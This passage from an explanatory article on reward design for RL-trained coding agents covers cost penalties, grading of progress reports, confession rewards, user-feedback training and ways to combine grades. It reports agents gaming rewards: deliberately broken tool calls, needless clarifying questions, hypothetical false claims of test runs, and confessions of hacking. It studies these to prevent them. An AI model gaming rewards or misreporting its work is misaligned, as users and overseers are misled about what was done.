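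**penalty(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) ÷ (k × (1 − q))**

Here x measures the effort in the rollout, and k and q set the shape of the curve. If q is 0, the formula reduces to x, which is a flat penalty. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, it becomes 2 × (√(1 + x) − 1). These values are again illustrative, and a developer would scale the result down to fit the reward:

| Effort so far | Penalty so far | Added by 5 more units |
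|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 24 | 8.00 | 0.95 |
| 99 | 18.00 | 0.49 |

Five extra units add about four times as much to the penalty at the start of a rollout as they do after 99 units. Cursor's reason is that users notice extra effort more on a task that needs only a few tool calls than on one that needs hundreds. A developer waiting for a one-line fix will mind five unnecessary searches, but probably won't notice them during an hour-long task.

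The curve also weakens the incentive to give up on long tasks. With these values, stopping at 3 units instead of continuing to 99 reduces the penalty by 16, compared with 96 under a linear penalty with the same starting rate. But Cursor mentions no exemption for failed rollouts. If the penalty applies to them, giving up early still earns a higher reward on a task the agent has almost no chance of solving. Because the curve flattens, it also does little to discourage further steps in a rollout that has already run for hundreds.

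Cursor bases its penalty curve on how users experience effort. Cognition's reward is instead based on what users pay. The tenth dollar adds as much to the bill as the first, so a penalty meant to represent the bill should rise linearly with cost.

### What should count as cost?

Xiaomi's penalty counts only the tokens that the model generates. An agent could therefore print a 50,000-token log file with almost no penalty, although the text takes up context and may make every later turn more expensive. Cursor's x is a weighted sum that includes the tokens in tool output and in the model's reasoning, tool calls and final message, as well as the number of tool calls and turns. Cursor found that the penalty led the model to make several tool calls in parallel, which saves turns. KwaiKAT penalises parallel calls when their number exceeds its limit, so a developer who used both rules would have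 to tune them together.

A penalty that counts only part of the agent's work can raise the total cost. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* points out that a concise tool response may leave out information the agent needs, so the agent has to make more calls. The same could happen if a penalty made an agent read ten lines of a file at a time. Measuring cost over the whole task avoids this, because the extra calls count too.

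Penalising time is different from penalising tokens. Applied Compute trained a bug-finding model for Cognition that had to respond while a programmer was still working. The reward included a latency penalty, which the company calibrated using data on when users dropped off. The model ran on fast Cerebras hardware, so it could generate thousands of reasoning tokens and still respond in time. Cognition also offers a version of SWE-2.1 that runs ten times as fast as the ordinary one. An agent trained with a time penalty on fast hardware may be too slow on ordinary hardware.

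### How much do the penalties save?

In Cognition's published comparison, SWE-2 took fewer steps than the company's previous model, SWE-1.7. The comparison used 100 tasks from Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark, with three runs per task. SWE-1.7 averaged 127 steps, while SWE-2 averaged 98 at its highest effort level, 80 at the next one down and 53 at medium.

At medium effort, SWE-2 scored higher than SWE-1.7, took 58% fewer turns and cost 81% less. It also started editing sooner. The median run reached its first substantive edit at step 18, while SWE-1.7 took 48 steps to get that far. The higher score suggests that SWE-2 didn't shorten its runs by skipping work these tasks needed.

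We can't tell how much of this came from the cost penalty, because SWE-2 started from Kimi K3 and SWE-1.7 from the older Kimi K2.7, and Cognition also tripled the number of training environments. Cognition attributes the largest savings to the new model's ability to judge which parts of a codebase matter, though it believes the penalties helped. To isolate the penalty's effect, the company would have to train the same base model on the same tasks with and without the penalty.

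*SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) also reports using an "alternating length penalty" to encourage concise output without sacrificing correctness. Users still complained that the model explored too much and overthought simple tasks. A length penalty evidently doesn't guarantee an efficient agent, and its design or the underlying model's ability may matter more than whether one is used.

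MiMo-V2.6's token use rose during training despite a length penalty, generally along with its benchmark scores. Xiaomi says the penalty slowed the growth and helped the model to generalise, but gives no results from a run without it. A model that learns to solve harder tasks may need more tokens on average even while it wastes fewer on each one, so the rise doesn't show whether the penalty reduced waste.

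Swings in length can also destabilise training. Cognition found that rollout length often rose and fell during training and made it unstable. For SWE-2, it compared each reward with a length-weighted average of the group instead of the plain mean, and reports that this made training much more stable. If each rollout counts in proportion to its tokens, the average for the example with test-only rewards is 210,000 ÷ 260,000, or about 0.81, instead of 0.75. Summed over tokens, the positive advantages on the 210,000 tokens of A, B and C then exactly balance the negative ones on D's 50,000, and this balance holds for any rollout lengths.

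This evidently wasn't enough for longer tasks. Cognition changed its algorithms again for SWE-2.1 to control rollout length, but doesn't explain what it changed. It says that smaller swings in length let it train reliably on tasks lasting from a few minutes to many hours.

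## How are conciseness, format and progress reports graded?

Developers disclose little about how they grade the questions, progress updates and closing messages that a coding agent writes for its user. For Composer 2, Cursor lists rewards for coding style, rewards for communication, and product-specific penalties for poor tool calls, such as unfinished to-do items. It doesn't publish the communication reward's criteria, its weight, or the kind of grader that assigns it. Cursor also wrote rubrics to evaluate separately how the model handles ambiguous requests, standing instructions, questions that call for an answer rather than an edit, and interruptions mid-rollout. It presents these evaluations as tests of the model, not as rewards.

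Cursor aimed to improve Composer 2.5's communication style and effort calibration (matching the amount of work to the task). It thinks both matter in real use but that existing benchmarks measure them poorly. It gives no figures of its own for communication.

AI Engineer's *Agent Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, an account of a talk by Will Hang and Cathy Zhou of OpenAI, describes how Cosine trained agents for large corporate codebases. Cosine first gave partial credit for attempts, and its model began to optimise style and tone instead of producing working code. Cosine then gave credit only if the code passed its tests. For working code, a model judge penalised verbosity, emojis and unprofessional presentation. The grader also rewarded the agent for running tests, reading terminal output and checking lint results (automated warnings about code) before reporting success. Before training, some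 rollouts ran to more than 100 messages. Zhou describes a tighter sequence afterwards but gives no final count.

In the same talk, Hang advised choosing tasks where success is unambiguous and grading doesn't depend on taste. Whether a message is concise, well formatted or timely is partly a matter of taste, but a grader can still check some of it.

### Conciseness

A program can count words exactly, but the count doesn't show whether a message contains what the user needs. Suppose the agent has fixed the crash on blank time limits and run the settings tests, but couldn't run the Windows tests in its sandbox. The user needs to know what the program now does, where the code changed, which tests passed and which didn't run. Here are three possible closing messages:

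| Closing message | Words | Needed facts stated |
|---|---|---|
| "A blank time limit now gives the default." | 8 | 1 of 4 |
| "A blank time limit now gives the default. I changed only `read_limit`. The settings tests pass, but I couldn't run the Windows tests." | 23 | 4 of 4 |
| The second message, plus an account of every search and every file opened | 160 | 4 of 4 |

A penalty on word count favours the first message, which omits the warning about Windows. A model judge may make the opposite mistake, because model judges often give longer answers higher scores and an account of every search can look thorough. A developer can test a judge for this by padding a report with repetition and checking that the score doesn't rise.

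It makes more sense to grade the content first:

**coverage = needed facts stated ÷ needed facts**

The grader then compares lengths only among messages with full coverage, so the second message wins. Qodo, which makes a code review system, used a related measure to train GPT-5 to answer questions about large repositories. According to AI Engineer, the reward was the share of relevant facts that the agent retrieved, and this share rose from 0.68 to 0.74. This measure doesn't limit length, because an extra fact can't lower the score.

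Someone also has to decide which facts the user needs. A list based only on the issue would leave out the problem with the Windows tests, which arose during the rollout, so the grader also needs the log.

A strict word limit can also make an agent's work worse. Anthropic reports in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that on April 16, 2026, it added an instruction to the prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, because its new model, Opus 4.7, tended to be verbose. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. While investigating complaints about quality, Anthropic removed individual lines from the prompt and ran broader evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April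 20.

This was a change to a prompt, not to training. Anthropic says it hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, but doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that the text between tool calls helps the model as well as the user, since it stays in the context and may contain notes that the model needs later.

A trained agent could also respond to a word limit by moving text elsewhere. Cursor had already found its model leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments. A grader that counts only the words in messages would miss these. A developer who adds a brevity reward should rerun a broad set of coding evaluations, since Anthropic's first set missed the problem.

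### Format

A parser can check whether a closing message has the required headings, or whether a JSON object (structured text that programs can read) has the right fields, but not whether the structure helps the reader or the contents are true. If a product requires the headings "Cause", "Change" and "Tests", rollout C can pass this check by writing under "Tests" that the full suite passes, whether or not it does.

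In *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi grades office-style training tasks using programs to check fixed properties, such as file formats and database values, and model judges to assess open-ended content. The team looks for disagreement between repeated judgements by one model, and between different judge models, as a sign that a criterion is ambiguous. The same split between programs and model judges would work for an agent's reports. But judges can also agree on a criterion that makes no difference to the reader, such as requiring a heading that nobody needs.

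A more direct way to find out whether a text helps is to have someone use it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CODESKILL*, did this for "skills", short instruction files that a coding agent can consult on later tasks. They trained a small model to write them. A model judge scored each skill for qualities such as format, specificity and whether an agent could act on it. Because a plausible skill can still be useless, the team also ran a coding agent with the skill and compared the result with the agent's average without it:

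**reward = λ × quality + alignment × (result with the skill − average result without it)**

λ is the weight on the judge's quality score. Alignment, from 0 to 1, measures whether the agent followed the skill. Suppose the agent normally solves a task 40% of the time, solves it with the skill, and gets an alignment score of 0.5. The second part of the reward is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.4), or 0.3. A neatly formatted skill that the agent ignored would get nothing for this part.

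A developer could grade closing messages in a similar way. A second model would read only the message and answer questions about what changed, which tests ran and what remains to be done. The grader would compare those answers with the log, so a clear but false report would score badly. Headings would earn credit only if they made the answers more accurate. The second model is an imperfect substitute for a person because it can extract facts from a dense paragraph that a busy programmer would skip.

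### Instructions that the reward doesn't measure

Many products put their communication rules in the harness's instructions. A rule might tell the agent to send an update before a long command. Xiaomi considered training MiMo-V2.6 in production harnesses such as Codex, but decided they were a poor fit because they contain many instructions that the task reward doesn't measure. Xiaomi worried that the model would ignore those instructions.

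For example, suppose two rollouts both pass the tests, but one sends 20 updates, as instructed, and the other sends none. If the tests are the only grader, both earn 1, so the reward doesn't favour sending updates. If the updates take 1,000 tokens in total and the developer also deducts 0.05 for every 10,000 tokens, the rollout that followed the instruction earns 0.005 less, so training slightly discourages following the instruction.

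Xiaomi gives this as a reason for its design but doesn't report an experiment. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect. The team trained a 36-billion-parameter agent with simulated users who had preferences about how it should ask questions. One test user wanted every question in JSON, a preference that never appeared in training. When the team left out the reward for following preferences, compliance with the JSON preference fell from about 100% to about 30% during training.

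The score counts only tasks on which the agent asked a question, so it could also change if the agent began asking questions on different tasks, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large fall. The model could already follow the instruction, and it stopped doing so while training rewarded other things.

Xiaomi's solution was to train in small harnesses without the extra instructions. This avoids teaching the model to ignore them, but it doesn't teach the model to follow them. Cursor trains Composer in the harness its customers use and adds reward terms for what the product requires, including the penalty for unfinished to-do items. An agent could still avoid that penalty by marking items as finished without doing them, or by never making a list.

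### Six checks for progress reports

How often an agent should report depends on the task and the user. Someone waiting for a one-line fix may want no updates, while someone supervising a long migration may want one at every major decision. Long silences can also be a problem. Anthropic found that Claude Code sometimes thought for so long that its interface appeared frozen. The simulated users in Sun and colleagues' study include one who wants at least three questions, one who answers questions only at the start and one who wants none. A grader therefore needs to be given the user's request or the product's promised behaviour.

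A single progress update is also hard to reward separately. Deducting from the final reward for a confusing message affects the whole rollout and not just that message, as it does for a malformed tool call. This is one reason Cursor trains with hints at individual turns.

A grader that reads the finished rollout can also judge an update unfairly in hindsight. An agent may report at step 20 that the fault is probably in the settings parser, then discover at step 40 that it isn't. The earlier update was still honest and useful. The grader should compare each update with the log up to that point, not with the final answer.

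"Reports progress well" is too vague for a judge to mark consistently, so a developer could replace it with six yes-or-no checks. To apply them to the example, suppose A sends two updates. In the first, it explains the cause of the crash and its planned fix, and in the second, it says that the Windows tests can't run in the sandbox. It repeats that warning in its closing message. C also explains its plan, then sends seven messages saying that the work is going well. It spends half its tokens in the wrong file without mentioning this, and claims in its closing message that it ran the full test suite.

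| Check | A | C | How an agent could satisfy it emptily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first edit, does a message give the suspected cause and the planned change? | Yes | Yes | Write a plan that would fit any bug |
| Does every update contain a new finding, decision or problem? | Yes | No | Report trivial findings, such as the length of a file |
| Does the next message mention any obstacle or change of plan? | Yes | No | Keep the plan too vague to change |
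| Do updates arrive as often as the user or product requires? | Yes | Yes | Send "Still working" at regular intervals |
| Does the log support every claim about completed work? | Yes | No | Make no claims, or run a trivial test and report it |
| Does the closing message name everything unfinished or untested? | Yes | No | Add the same general warning to every message |

A passes all six checks and C passes two. Some checks penalize empty messages that would pass others. For example, "Still working" passes the check on frequency but fails the one on new information. An agent that makes no claims would pass the check against the log, but its closing message would score low on coverage because it wouldn't say which tests passed.

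Counting the six checks equally would be a mistake. If C wrote informative updates and admitted its detour but kept the false claim, it would pass four checks, the same number as an honest rollout with dull, infrequent updates. The false claim is much worse, because users can easily notice a dull update but have to read the log to discover that a test never ran. They may merge the patch because they believe the claim.

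### Comparing claims with the log

To check a closing message, the grader splits it into separate claims and looks for evidence of each:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "I changed only `read_limit`." | The patch changes no other function |
| "I reproduced the crash." | A command before the first edit produced the reported error |
| "I ran the full test suite." | A command started the whole suite, and its output lists the tests that ran |
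| "All tests pass." | A complete run after the last edit had no failures |

A script can find much of this evidence if the harness records commands and results in a consistent format. For looser wording, such as "everything looks good", a model judge can decide how a user would understand it. C's log contains no command that runs the full suite, so the claim fails.

A test run from before the last edit doesn't support a claim about the final patch. A successful command isn't sufficient evidence either, since KwaiKAT found that a test command can report success without running any tests.

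Cosine rewards the agent for checking its work before reporting success, which encourages it to gather evidence but doesn't ensure that its report matches that evidence. An agent could run one test file, earn the credit and then claim that the whole suite passes. Sun and colleagues rewarded correct answers, good questions and adherence to preferences, but not truthful claims. People who tried the trained agent complained that it claimed to have verified its work when the tests couldn't run. They had a similar complaint about the original model, so the training probably didn't cause the problem, but it evidently didn't fix it.

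A judge can't check some claims against the log. For example, if an agent writes that it considered how a change affects other parts of the program, the log may show which files it opened but not what it considered. A judge that rejects every such claim would discourage useful explanations. It seems better to require log evidence for claims about actions and results, and to assess explanations against the code.

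A product could also have the harness write the factual part of the report. The harness would list the test commands that ran after the last edit, with their results, and the model would add only the explanation. The model could still misinterpret the results, but the user would have the correct list next to its message.

### A separate reward for confessing

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduces a method for training a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. After its normal answer, the model writes a second output, called a confession. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking on stress tests meant to provoke scheming, hacking or disregard for instructions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions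 to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*.

Suppose C earns 1 for passing the tests and can earn another 1 for an honest confession. It gets both rewards if it admits that it never ran the full suite, but only the first if it repeats its false claim that it did. With a single reward that deducted 0.5 for an admitted fault, C would earn more by hiding the fault, unless the grader could find it some other way.

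Willison (2026) quotes Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI, who compare the method to an anonymous tip line. The model can turn itself in, collect a reward for doing so and still keep the original reward. They argue that models are less likely to game the confession reward than an ordinary task reward, and hypothesize that it will make confessions as honest as possible.

Particle News' *OpenAI tests confession channel to get AI models to admit misbehavior* reports an average confession probability of 74.3%, with the model confessing at least half the time in 11 of 12 test suites. It also reports a false-negative rate of 4.4%. The two rates can't be shares of the same violations, because confessing to 74.3% of them would leave 25.7% unadmitted. The 4.4% may instead be a share of all responses, including those with nothing to confess.

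eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* notes that the experiments were relatively small and that the method exposes misbehaviour without correcting the main reward. In the example, C's closing message would still mislead a user who didn't read the confession, and the test reward would still reinforce the false claim. A comparison with the log could catch this particular claim without a confession. Confessions would be more useful for faults that the log doesn't clearly show, such as an agent knowing that its fix merely hides a symptom.

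### Simulated users

Training an agent to communicate requires a user for it to talk to, so Sun and colleagues had a language model play one. They had a model rewrite detailed bug reports as vague requests, which cut the average length from 194 words to 11. The simulated user had the full report and answered the agent's questions from it. The main coding task was to find the functions that needed changing, not to write the fix.

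The simulator classified each question by how much effort it would take to answer:

- **Low effort:** the answer is in the full report.
- **Medium effort:** the report doesn't contain the answer, and the user has to think before saying "I don't know".
- **High effort:** the user would have to inspect the code, debug it or look something up.

The reward added a question score and a preference score to the task result. The agent earned 0.05 if all its questions were low-effort, but lost 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. It earned another 0.05 for fully following the user's preference and lost reward for violations, such as 0.1 for a wordy question to a user who wanted brief ones, or 1 for any question to a user who wanted none. Programs scored 6 of the 20 preferences by counting questions or checking when the agent asked them, and a model judge scored most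 of the others.

The published formula for the advantage then limits each rollout's total reward to between 0 and 1, so a rollout with a perfect task result could lose reward for bad questions but couldn't gain any for good ones.

In preliminary experiments, an agent that received neither bonuses nor penalties for its questions asked an average of 4.65 questions, and 51% of them were good. With penalties alone, it averaged 0.81 questions, and 90% were good. Adding a small bonus raised the average to 1.10, with 93% good. The penalties stopped most of the poor questions, and the bonus seems to have kept the agent from asking too few.

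The team then trained the agent with different parts of the reward and tested it on vague requests:

| Reward used in training | Task score | Low-effort sessions | Preferences followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Task only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Task and questions | 55.5 | 87.2% | 47.3% |
| Task and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8% | 94.2% |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

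Each part of the reward mostly improved what it measured. Training on the task alone made the agent better at finding functions but worse at following preferences. The full reward improved both aspects of communication with almost no loss in task score. The results were similar when other language models played the user, so the agent hadn't just learned one simulator's habits.

The benefit for complete bug fixes is less certain. On 100 repair tasks with vague requests, the success rate rose from 29% to about 36%. With the original detailed reports, it fell from 55.8% to about 53%, which could be due to chance.

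The team also recruited 33 people with programming experience to work with three agents on 100 tasks. Participants rated the trained agent 3.75 on average, compared with 3.45 for the original model and 3.79 for GPT-5. The trained agent fixed 71% of the problems and the original fixed 70%, so the better rating probably came from its communication. In 79% of cases, people thought the number of questions was about right.

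However, the trained agent asked these people more high-effort questions than the other two agents, although such questions had remained rare in simulation. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulator's estimates of effort. The participants could also read the full problem description and the reference patch, so an ordinary user who had written a vague request might have found the questions harder to answer.

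### Feedback from real users

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains on its users' reactions. They argue that simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current model, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the weights. It then runs its evaluations to check for regressions before releasing the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

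Cursor tested the method by comparing versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. The agent's edits remained in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't give margins of error. These measures cover the whole interaction, so a dissatisfied follow-up could be a response to bad code, a confusing message or a long wait.

Cursor had earlier used live feedback to train Tab, its model for suggesting edits as a programmer types. Shomil Jain reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. User feedback can evidently help a model learn when not to interrupt, at least when each suggestion gets a quick and clear response. Progress updates don't get such a response, because a satisfied user usually does nothing after reading one.

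Live training also had two side effects. One arose because Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so those examples couldn't earn a negative reward. Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor fixed this by keeping such examples and treating them as negative.

The other side effect was that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 60% chance of being kept earns 0.2 on average, but one with a 40% chance earns −0.2, which is worse than asking. Asking makes sense if the request is ambiguous, but it only delays the work if the request is clear and the task is difficult.

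Jackson and colleagues say that the incentive never reversed, and that without a correction the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward, but doesn't publish the new formula. Sun and colleagues' reward would partly counter this incentive, because it deducts points for questions the user can't easily answer. It still wouldn't deduct points for an easy question that merely postpones a difficult edit.

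User feedback is less useful for detecting false claims. If C's patch works, a user who reads that the full suite passed has no reason to complain. If the patch later breaks something, the user may complain only after the training cycle ends, or may never connect the fault to the closing message. A reward based only on satisfaction could therefore favour confident reports over accurate ones.

Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents work on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. That should make it easier to tell whether the user is satisfied, but probably harder to tell which messages along the way were helpful.

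## How are separate grades combined into one training signal?

One rollout may now have a test result, a patch score, a count of tool errors and a grade for its closing report. The update needs a single advantage for each token, so the developer has to decide how much a tidy patch counts against a working one, and how much an honest report counts against both. The usual approach is to combine the grades into one reward before comparing the rollouts in a group. These are invented grades for the four example rollouts, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

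| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Patch | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Report | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

D's report scores well because it admits that the fix is incomplete, while C's report claims a test run that never happened.

### Adding grades

A weighted sum gives each grade a fixed share of the reward:

**reward = w₁ × tests + w₂ × patch + w₃ × report**

The choice of weights can change the ranking:

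| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Advantage | 0.235 | 0.115 | 0.075 | −0.425 |
| Reward with weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Advantage | 0.22 | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

With the first set of weights, every working patch scores higher than the failed one. With the second, C and D get the same score, so training discourages a working fix as much as a broken one.

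The worst case is a pass with zeros for everything else, compared with a failure that has perfect marks for everything else. The pass earns w₁ and the failure earns w₂ + w₃, so a pass always outranks a failure only if:

**w₁ > w₂ + w₃**

For a passing rollout always to outscore a failing one, the tests need more than half of the total weight, so having the largest weight isn't enough. If the tests have a weight of 0.4 and the patch and report have 0.3 each, a rollout that passes the tests but scores 0.1 on the other two gets 0.46, while one that fails the tests but scores 0.9 on the other two gets 0.54. Partial credit makes the condition stricter. If a failed rollout can score 0.8 on the tests by passing four out of five, passing them all adds only 0.2 times the tests' weight, and the tests would need more than five-sixths of the total.

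Even when the weights meet the condition, so that every success outranks every failure, training can still favour code that never works, because it raises the average reward. On a hard task with the first set of weights, a real attempt might pass 30% of the time but leave a messy patch and a confusing report, each graded 0.3. Its average reward is 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30. A small, neat edit that never works, with an honest report, averages 0.36 if the patch and report are each graded 0.9.

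A sum also lets good grades make up for a bad one. C's false claim lowers its report grade from perhaps 0.9 to 0.2, but with the first set of weights, this reduces its reward by only 0.14.

### Multiplying and gating

If the software multiplies the grades instead, a test result of 0 makes the whole reward 0:

**reward = tests × patch × report**

Multiplying the grades gives rewards of 0.81, 0.32, 0.16 and 0, and advantages of about 0.49, 0, −0.16 and −0.32. Training now discourages C even though its patch works. A developer may want that for a false claim, but a grader's mistake can change the product just as much. If a judge wrongly gives A's report 0.1, A's reward falls from 0.81 to 0.09, below those of B and C. With the weighted sum, the same mistake would only reduce A's reward from 0.96 to 0.80. Each extra grade below 1 also shrinks the product, so five grades of 0.8 give a reward of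 only 0.33.

A gated sum is less severe. It keeps the weighted sum for rollouts that pass and gives the others nothing:

**reward = tests × (0.6 + 0.2 × patch + 0.2 × report)**

The rewards are then 0.96, 0.84, 0.80 and 0, and the advantages are 0.31, 0.19, 0.15 and −0.65. All three working patches get a positive advantage, and A gets the largest.

Both forms discard the other graders' scores for a failed rollout. D gets no credit for its honest report, and if all four rollouts fail, all four rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. A plain sum still ranks such a group, but only by patch and report, so the model learns to write cleaner patches and better reports while still failing the tests. SWE-RM's hybrid reward, which adds a reward model's score to the test result, also keeps a signal when every rollout fails, but that score is meant to predict whether the patch works.

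Some rewards mix the two forms, such as the one Li and colleagues use to train a skill writer. The product part avoids penalizing the writer when an agent ignores the skill and then fails. But the judge's quality score is a separate, ungated term, so a plausible skill that no agent follows still earns some reward.

### How a grade's spread changes its weight

The weights a developer chooses can differ from the ones training applies. Subtracting the group's mean removes whatever the rollouts have in common, so a grade affects the update only to the extent that it varies within the group. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.43 for the tests, 0.19 for the patch grades and 0.29 for the report grades. The tests have a weight of 0.6 and the patch grades 0.2, so the tests nominally count three times as much, but in this group they have nearly seven times the influence. A judge that gives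 every patch between 0.6 and 0.8 has little effect, whatever its weight.

*MO-GRPO* (2025) identifies this bias towards high-variance rewards as a weakness of GRPO, because an agent can raise its total by concentrating on the reward that varies most. It corrects for this by reweighting each reward according to its variance. In tests on tasks including machine translation and instruction following, this avoided reward hacking and made learning more stable.

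Dividing the combined advantages by the group's standard deviation causes a different problem. Rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.98 give the same advantages as 1, 1, 1 and 0, so a trivial style fault counts as much as a failed test. Cursor leaves out the division for this reason, and Xiaomi also leaves it out.

The division also hides differences in reward. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards. One rollout earns neither reward. The other has the same advantage after the division whether it earns one reward or both.

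### Normalising each grade separately

GDPO, developed at NVIDIA, changes the order of the steps. Instead of adding the grades and then normalising the total, it normalises each grade within the group and then adds the results:

**normalised grade = (grade − group mean for that grade) ÷ group standard deviation for that grade**

With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the example gives:

| | A | B | C | D |
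|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, normalised | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| Patch, normalised | 1.17 | −1.43 | 0.65 | −0.39 |
| Report, normalised | 0.69 | 0.34 | −1.71 | 0.69 |
| Weighted sum | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.13 | −0.98 |

Each grade now has influence in proportion to its weight. The patch grades had the smallest spread, so they gain the most influence, and C now ties with B. A second normalisation, across the whole training batch, stops the advantages from growing as the developer adds graders.

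In the example with two rollouts, GDPO makes the winner's advantage twice as large when the winner earns both rewards instead of one. But GDPO doesn't recover every lost distinction. Liu and colleagues give a case with three rollouts, where two earn only the first reward and one earns only the second. They write that GDPO would give these rollouts non-zero advantages, but if the two rewards have equal weight, the normalised values cancel and all three advantages are zero.

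GDPO also doesn't stop normalisation from magnifying trivial differences. Patch grades of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89 normalise to 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. With a weight of 0.2, the last rollout loses about 0.35, a third of what D loses for failing the tests. A developer who uses GDPO with a judge that gives fine-grained grades should probably round them or set a minimum for the standard deviation.

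The NVIDIA team first compared the methods on tool calling. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format, and repeated each experiment five times. These are the averages on a benchmark of function calls:

| Training method | Correct calls | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
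| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The 0% after dropping the division probably occurred because the reward for correct calls, which ran from −3 to 3, dominated the sum, while the format reward ran only from 0 to 1. Without the division, the developer is responsible for putting the grades on comparable scales.

The team then trained models on competition mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Staying within the limit is much easier than answering correctly. With either method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, and its correctness fell at first. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the team reduced the weight on the length reward to 0.75 and then to 0.5, with little effect. Answers to the hardest problems clearly became longer only when the weight was reduced to 0.25.

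A gate worked better. When a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct, the 7-billion-parameter model did better on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition:

| Training method | AIME accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length reward for any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length reward for any short answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
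| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Without the gate, both methods made the model less accurate than before training. Adding the gate gained 4.6 points with GDPO and 3.1 with GRPO, while switching from GRPO to GDPO gained 2.9 points without the gate and 4.4 with it. So the choice of reward mattered about as much as the choice of normalisation. With the gate, reducing the weight on length also had a steady, predictable effect.

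In the last experiment, the same model wrote solutions to programming problems. The rewards were the share of test cases passed, a gated length reward, and a reward for code that ran without errors. GDPO's pass rates were within a point of GRPO's on all four test sets, and it produced fewer overlong answers and fewer crashes. On one set, 10.6% of GDPO's answers were overlong, compared with 14.7% of GRPO's. These results come from single answers by small models, not long sessions in a repository, so they are weak evidence of how GDPO would work for a coding agent.

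### Xiaomi's offline rubrics

*MiMo-V2.6* describes two ways of adding quality grades to the test result, which Xiaomi uses on different tasks. The first, Groupwise Reward Synthesis, is for some of the tasks that the model usually solves. In many groups on these tasks, every rollout passes, so the tests alone give no signal.

The task-specific behaviour rubrics described earlier are part of this method. The agent that writes them also writes a solution rubric, which covers the stated requirements, edge cases and consistency with the surrounding code. Either rubric can require something that every earlier attempt missed, as long as the task calls for it.

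The software multiplies the test result by the scores from both rubrics:

**reward = test result × solution score × behaviour score**

Suppose we replace Xiaomi's two scores with the example's patch and report grades, and remove D so that every rollout passes. The rewards are then 0.81, 0.32 and 0.16, with a mean of 0.43. The advantages are 0.38, −0.11 and −0.27, whereas a test-only reward would make them all 0. Training therefore discourages B and C, although both fixed the bug. That seems reasonable on a task the agent can already solve, because it has little left to learn about passing the tests. Discouraging a messy success could do more harm on a task the agent rarely solves.

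### Moving advantage between passing rollouts

For its other coding tasks, Xiaomi mainly uses Groupwise Advantage Redistribution, which in its basic form never penalizes a working patch. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in detail. The software keeps only groups of rollouts that include both passes and failures. It puts all 16 rollouts for a task into one workspace with the repository, the patches and the test output, and a grader agent compares them.

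The grader first reads a turn-by-turn summary of the rollouts, then looks up the parts that need a closer look, and can run checks of its own. It has to cite evidence for every criticism. Comparing attempts side by side makes unnecessary code easier to notice, because another patch may have solved the same problem without it. Failed attempts also help the grader understand the task, but it ranks only the passing ones. It scores each of them from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

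| Criterion | Weight | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable approach | 0.30 | Hiding a symptom instead of fixing the cause |
| Precision | 0.25 | Scattered special cases or redundant fallbacks |
| Minimal changes | 0.20 | Unrelated refactoring or unneeded helper functions |
| No side effects | 0.15 | Changes to behaviour outside the task |
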